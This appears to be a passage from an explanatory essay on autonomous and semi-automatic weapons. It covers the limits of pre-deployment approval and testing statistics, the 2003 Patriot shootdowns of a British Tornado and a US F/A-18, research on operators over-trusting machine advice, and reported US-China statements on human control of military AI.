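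The International Committee of the Red Cross and many campaigners reply that good engineering cannot replace human judgment about a particular attack. In its 2021 position, the committee objected that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The law of war requires the people who plan and carry out an attack to judge whether the target is a military one at that time and whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive. The approvers considered only the type of target, which is the same whether a launcher is in an empty field or beside a school.

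A target's surroundings can matter more than anything else about it. This spring the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a primary school beside an Iranian naval base in Minab. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. NDTV does not connect it with an autonomous weapon, but no approval of a missile or drone, however thorough, could have established who was in the school.

The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It wants to limit the others by type of target, area, duration and situation, with supervisors who can step in, but it does not ask for a person to approve every shot. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has gone further and called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which he described as "morally repugnant".

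Defenders of the American approach can answer that a commander can make the legal judgement in advance for a small area and a short time. They can add that automation might prevent some tragedies. Several targeting experts hope software could check a proposed target against public maps and flag anything odd for a person to review.

The Red Cross makes a good objection to spreading control out, which is that everyone may come to rely on someone else. For example, a tester may assume that commanders will keep the munition away from villages, while the commander assumes it was tested near them.

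The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest, since both accept limits on time, area and targets. They differ over whether judging an area in advance counts as judging an attack inside it. Treating the first as the second seems reasonable for an empty stretch of sea over the next ten minutes, but is much less reasonable for an inhabited valley over six hours, because by the end the commander's information about the valley is six hours old.

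This problem can arise even when a person has aimed the weapon. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or whether the commander would be responsible if doing so broke the law of war.

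### What people still decide after fielding

Once the Army has the munition, it still has to decide whether to use it in a given war. The rules of engagement might allow it only against launchers that have already fired, or ban its use within five kilometres of any town. Within those rules, a unit's commander chooses which valley it searches, when, and for how long. The operator checks which software version is loaded and which targets it is set to attack, launches the munition, and may be able to call it off.

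These decisions can restrain a weapon faster than any approval can. A commander who learns that the munition has attacked a tractor can ground every one of them the same day, whereas a new senior review might take months. But this works only if the commander learns of the mistake. If the radio link drops after launch and nobody visits the valley afterwards, the Army may record the tractor as a launcher.

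The directive also says that a weapon's controls should clearly show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. A crew that misunderstands this division can fire by accident, as one American crew probably did in 2003.

Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference this year that he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit. He said people would need confidence that it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered" (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). Before a weapon has seen combat, most of that confidence has to come from tests.

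### What 300 successful tests can prove

Suppose testers fly the munition 300 times over a realistic mixture of launchers, trucks and tractors, and it never attacks the wrong thing. Few programmes could afford that many flights, and the result would impress the people briefed on it.

If the true chance of a wrong attack is *p* on each flight, the chance of 300 flights without one is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1 per cent, this is 0.049, so a munition with that failure rate would still pass about one time in twenty. The trial therefore supports, at 95 per cent confidence, only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives approximately the same limit. A rate just under 1 per cent would mean about 100 wrong attacks in 10,000 uses.

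| True failure rate | Chance of 300 trials without a failure | Wrong attacks expected in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 200 |
| 1% | 5% | 100 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 1 |

The munition's error rate may be far below 1 per cent, but 300 flights are too few to show that. A munition that would attack 50 wrong targets in 10,000 flights would also pass the test more than a fifth of the time. A single failure in the 300 flights would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6 per cent. To support a rate below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 flights without a failure. They can run that many in a simulator, but the result then depends on whether the simulated tractors look like real ones.

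The arithmetic also holds only if each flight is independent of the others and conditions in the war resemble those on the test range. If the Army tested the munition in a desert and sends it to a valley full of orchards and greenhouses, the 1 per cent figure no longer applies and the true figure is unknown.

An enemy makes this worse by looking for the conditions in which the weapon fails. Once enemy soldiers notice that the munition doesn't attack launchers under netting, or that it dives at any long tube on wheels, they will cover more launchers with netting and set out more wheeled tubes as decoys. The directive calls for tests against adversaries who adapt, which helps, but testers can only try the tricks they think of.

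Mistakes can also cluster. Every copy of the munition runs the same software, so 100 wrong attacks could all happen in one week of the harvest, before anyone has worked out what the munition is mistaking for a launcher.

Engineers then update the software. Strictly speaking, the 300 flights were evidence about the old version, and the new version hasn't flown yet. Testers can replay the old recordings to check whether it still handles familiar situations correctly. The directive requires new testing after such changes, and a substantial change should also send the munition back to senior review.

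Allen feared that requiring a full review for every retraining would create an insurmountable barrier, and pointed out that software gets worse as its surroundings change if nobody retrains it. He suggested that senior officials approve the process by which engineers collect new data and test each version, and specify beforehand which new features would need another review. Car regulators do something similar. Allen's approach is probably the only workable one for software that changes every month, but the officials would be approving a procedure for changing a weapon, and would know even less about the version that somebody eventually fires.

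### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, missiles from the US Army's Patriot air-defence system destroyed two allied aircraft in eleven days and killed three airmen. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

The original approval had been cautious. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, recounts the history in *Patriot Wars*. Engineers had adapted the system's automatic mode from Safeguard, which was built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to work much lower, among friendly aircraft. Early studies found the mode's logic too "brittle" for that, meaning that it coped badly with unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode.

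In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. There were stories of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no accident, and the Army concluded that the mode worked. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on it. The Army later gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers.

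By 2003 Patriot had been through decades of approvals, but the Army was still testing its new interceptor, the PAC-3, which destroys a target by hitting it. DOT&E, the office of the director of operational testing, had reported on it in October 2002. According to FlightGlobal, the Army had bought 92 of the missiles in three low-rate batches and planned to buy 72 more, while further operational tests were to demonstrate fixes. Full-rate production was not due until 2004.

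On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar detected it. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. They sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed both men aboard the Tornado.

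The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found a whole series of contributory causes:

- The Patriot computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, because it covered models from all over the world. A Tornado coming in to land fitted it.
- The Tornado's identification system had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.
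- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew spoke to headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

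If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. Control was spread over design, training, rules and operators, as the American approach recommends, and it failed at nearly every point.

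Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which was supposed to give people a chance to check again before it fired.

On 2 April, two American F/A-18 jets were flying back to their carrier from near Karbala. According to the official account in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then reported the missile too. Each report made the others seem more credible, and the centre ordered two launches. The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

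In Hawley's account, by contrast, radar interference had created a false track, and there was no missile. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor searched for a missile and found the F/A-18 instead. If Hawley is right, the precaution that commanders had added after the Tornado set off the launch, because the officer did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode.

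The official summary did not explain how the operators mistook the jet for a missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the summary also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but did not specify how. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, a criticism Hawley considered hindsight. Central Command eventually decided not to discipline anyone.

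Patriot also worked against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of those engagements succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles hurt anyone.

But those nine missiles arrived among some 41,000 coalition flights. With about 60 Patriot units watching, the board estimated that there were millions of occasions on which a unit might have observed a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault could kill. If there were two million such occasions, two wrong shots make a failure rate of one in a million. Testers would need about three million observations without an error to support a rate that low, so no affordable test would have revealed it. The pilots cared about the rate per engagement, which was much higher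 because two of the eleven targets were friendly.

The board blamed an identification system that had already performed poorly in exercises, poor sharing of information between units, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited a heavy missile attack better than a crowded sky. It recommended giving operators more control. The Air Force had already responded to the second shootdown by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific authority, even in self-defence, and they launched nothing more during the invasion. That order stopped the shootdowns, which approval and testing had not prevented, but it would have left the batteries nearly useless against ballistic missiles if Iraq had fired any more.

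Under the current directive, the three senior officials would probably not have to review a new weapon like Patriot in automatic mode if it protected a base against missiles, because supervised defences of that kind are exempt. Yet Patriot is the clearest American example of a supervised weapon killing the wrong people.

Misidentification remains a danger to friendly aircraft. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack, and all six crew ejected safely, according to a Central Command statement in Salina Post (2026). The cause was still under investigation at the time, so it is too early to blame automation.

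### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Much of the case for supervised weapons depends on operators noticing when the software is wrong. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army general described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the Army's study of the shootdowns, concluded that people are very poor at this job. They lose concentration when nothing happens for hours, and they stop checking after a long run of correct answers.

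Two experiments published by Colin Holbrook and colleagues in 2024 also found that people defer to machines. Volunteers controlling a simulated armed drone saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one image again without its mark and had to decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most people changed their minds. Their first answers had been right about 70 per cent of the time, but their final ones were right only about half the time. The experiments probably overstate how easily a good crew would defer, because the volunteers were not trained soldiers and the images went by too fast for anyone to feel sure, though a Patriot crew with a minute to interpret a symbol is also unsure.

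Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the directive, and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment, also published in 2024, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones with advice from either a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a brief introduction to a weapon's AI could be a poor substitute for expertise, but the researchers did not train anyone, so the experiment doesn't prove that a short course makes operators worse.

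Training can help if it shows crews that the machine can be wrong. The Army has added cases like those of 2003 to its Patriot courses and teaches operators to question the system's labels. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events didn't follow the script. Crews also moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. He still favoured a high level of automation against mass missile attacks, because a person trying to check everything would be overwhelmed.

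*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines Patriot and three airliners that such systems shot down, in 1988, 2014 and 2020. Its title reflects the critics' conclusion that a rule requiring a person at the controls may be satisfied without that person exercising much judgement, when they have little time, little information and good reason to trust the screen. Hawley had seen developers and commanders treat the requirement for "positive human control" as met if somebody was in the operator's seat.

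The new targeting doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, according to NDTV. The warning is useful, but the Army also needs enough people who have practised disagreeing with AI output to staff every shift, including nights.

### What the United States and China said in November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

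VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to depend on the machine's recommendations.

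Bessent also said, more broadly, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but he did not explain what involvement meant. A president who orders a campaign is involved, and so is an operator who watches a munition choose its own targets. The invasion of Iraq would have met his condition, since people launched it and a crew of soldiers fired at the Tornado.
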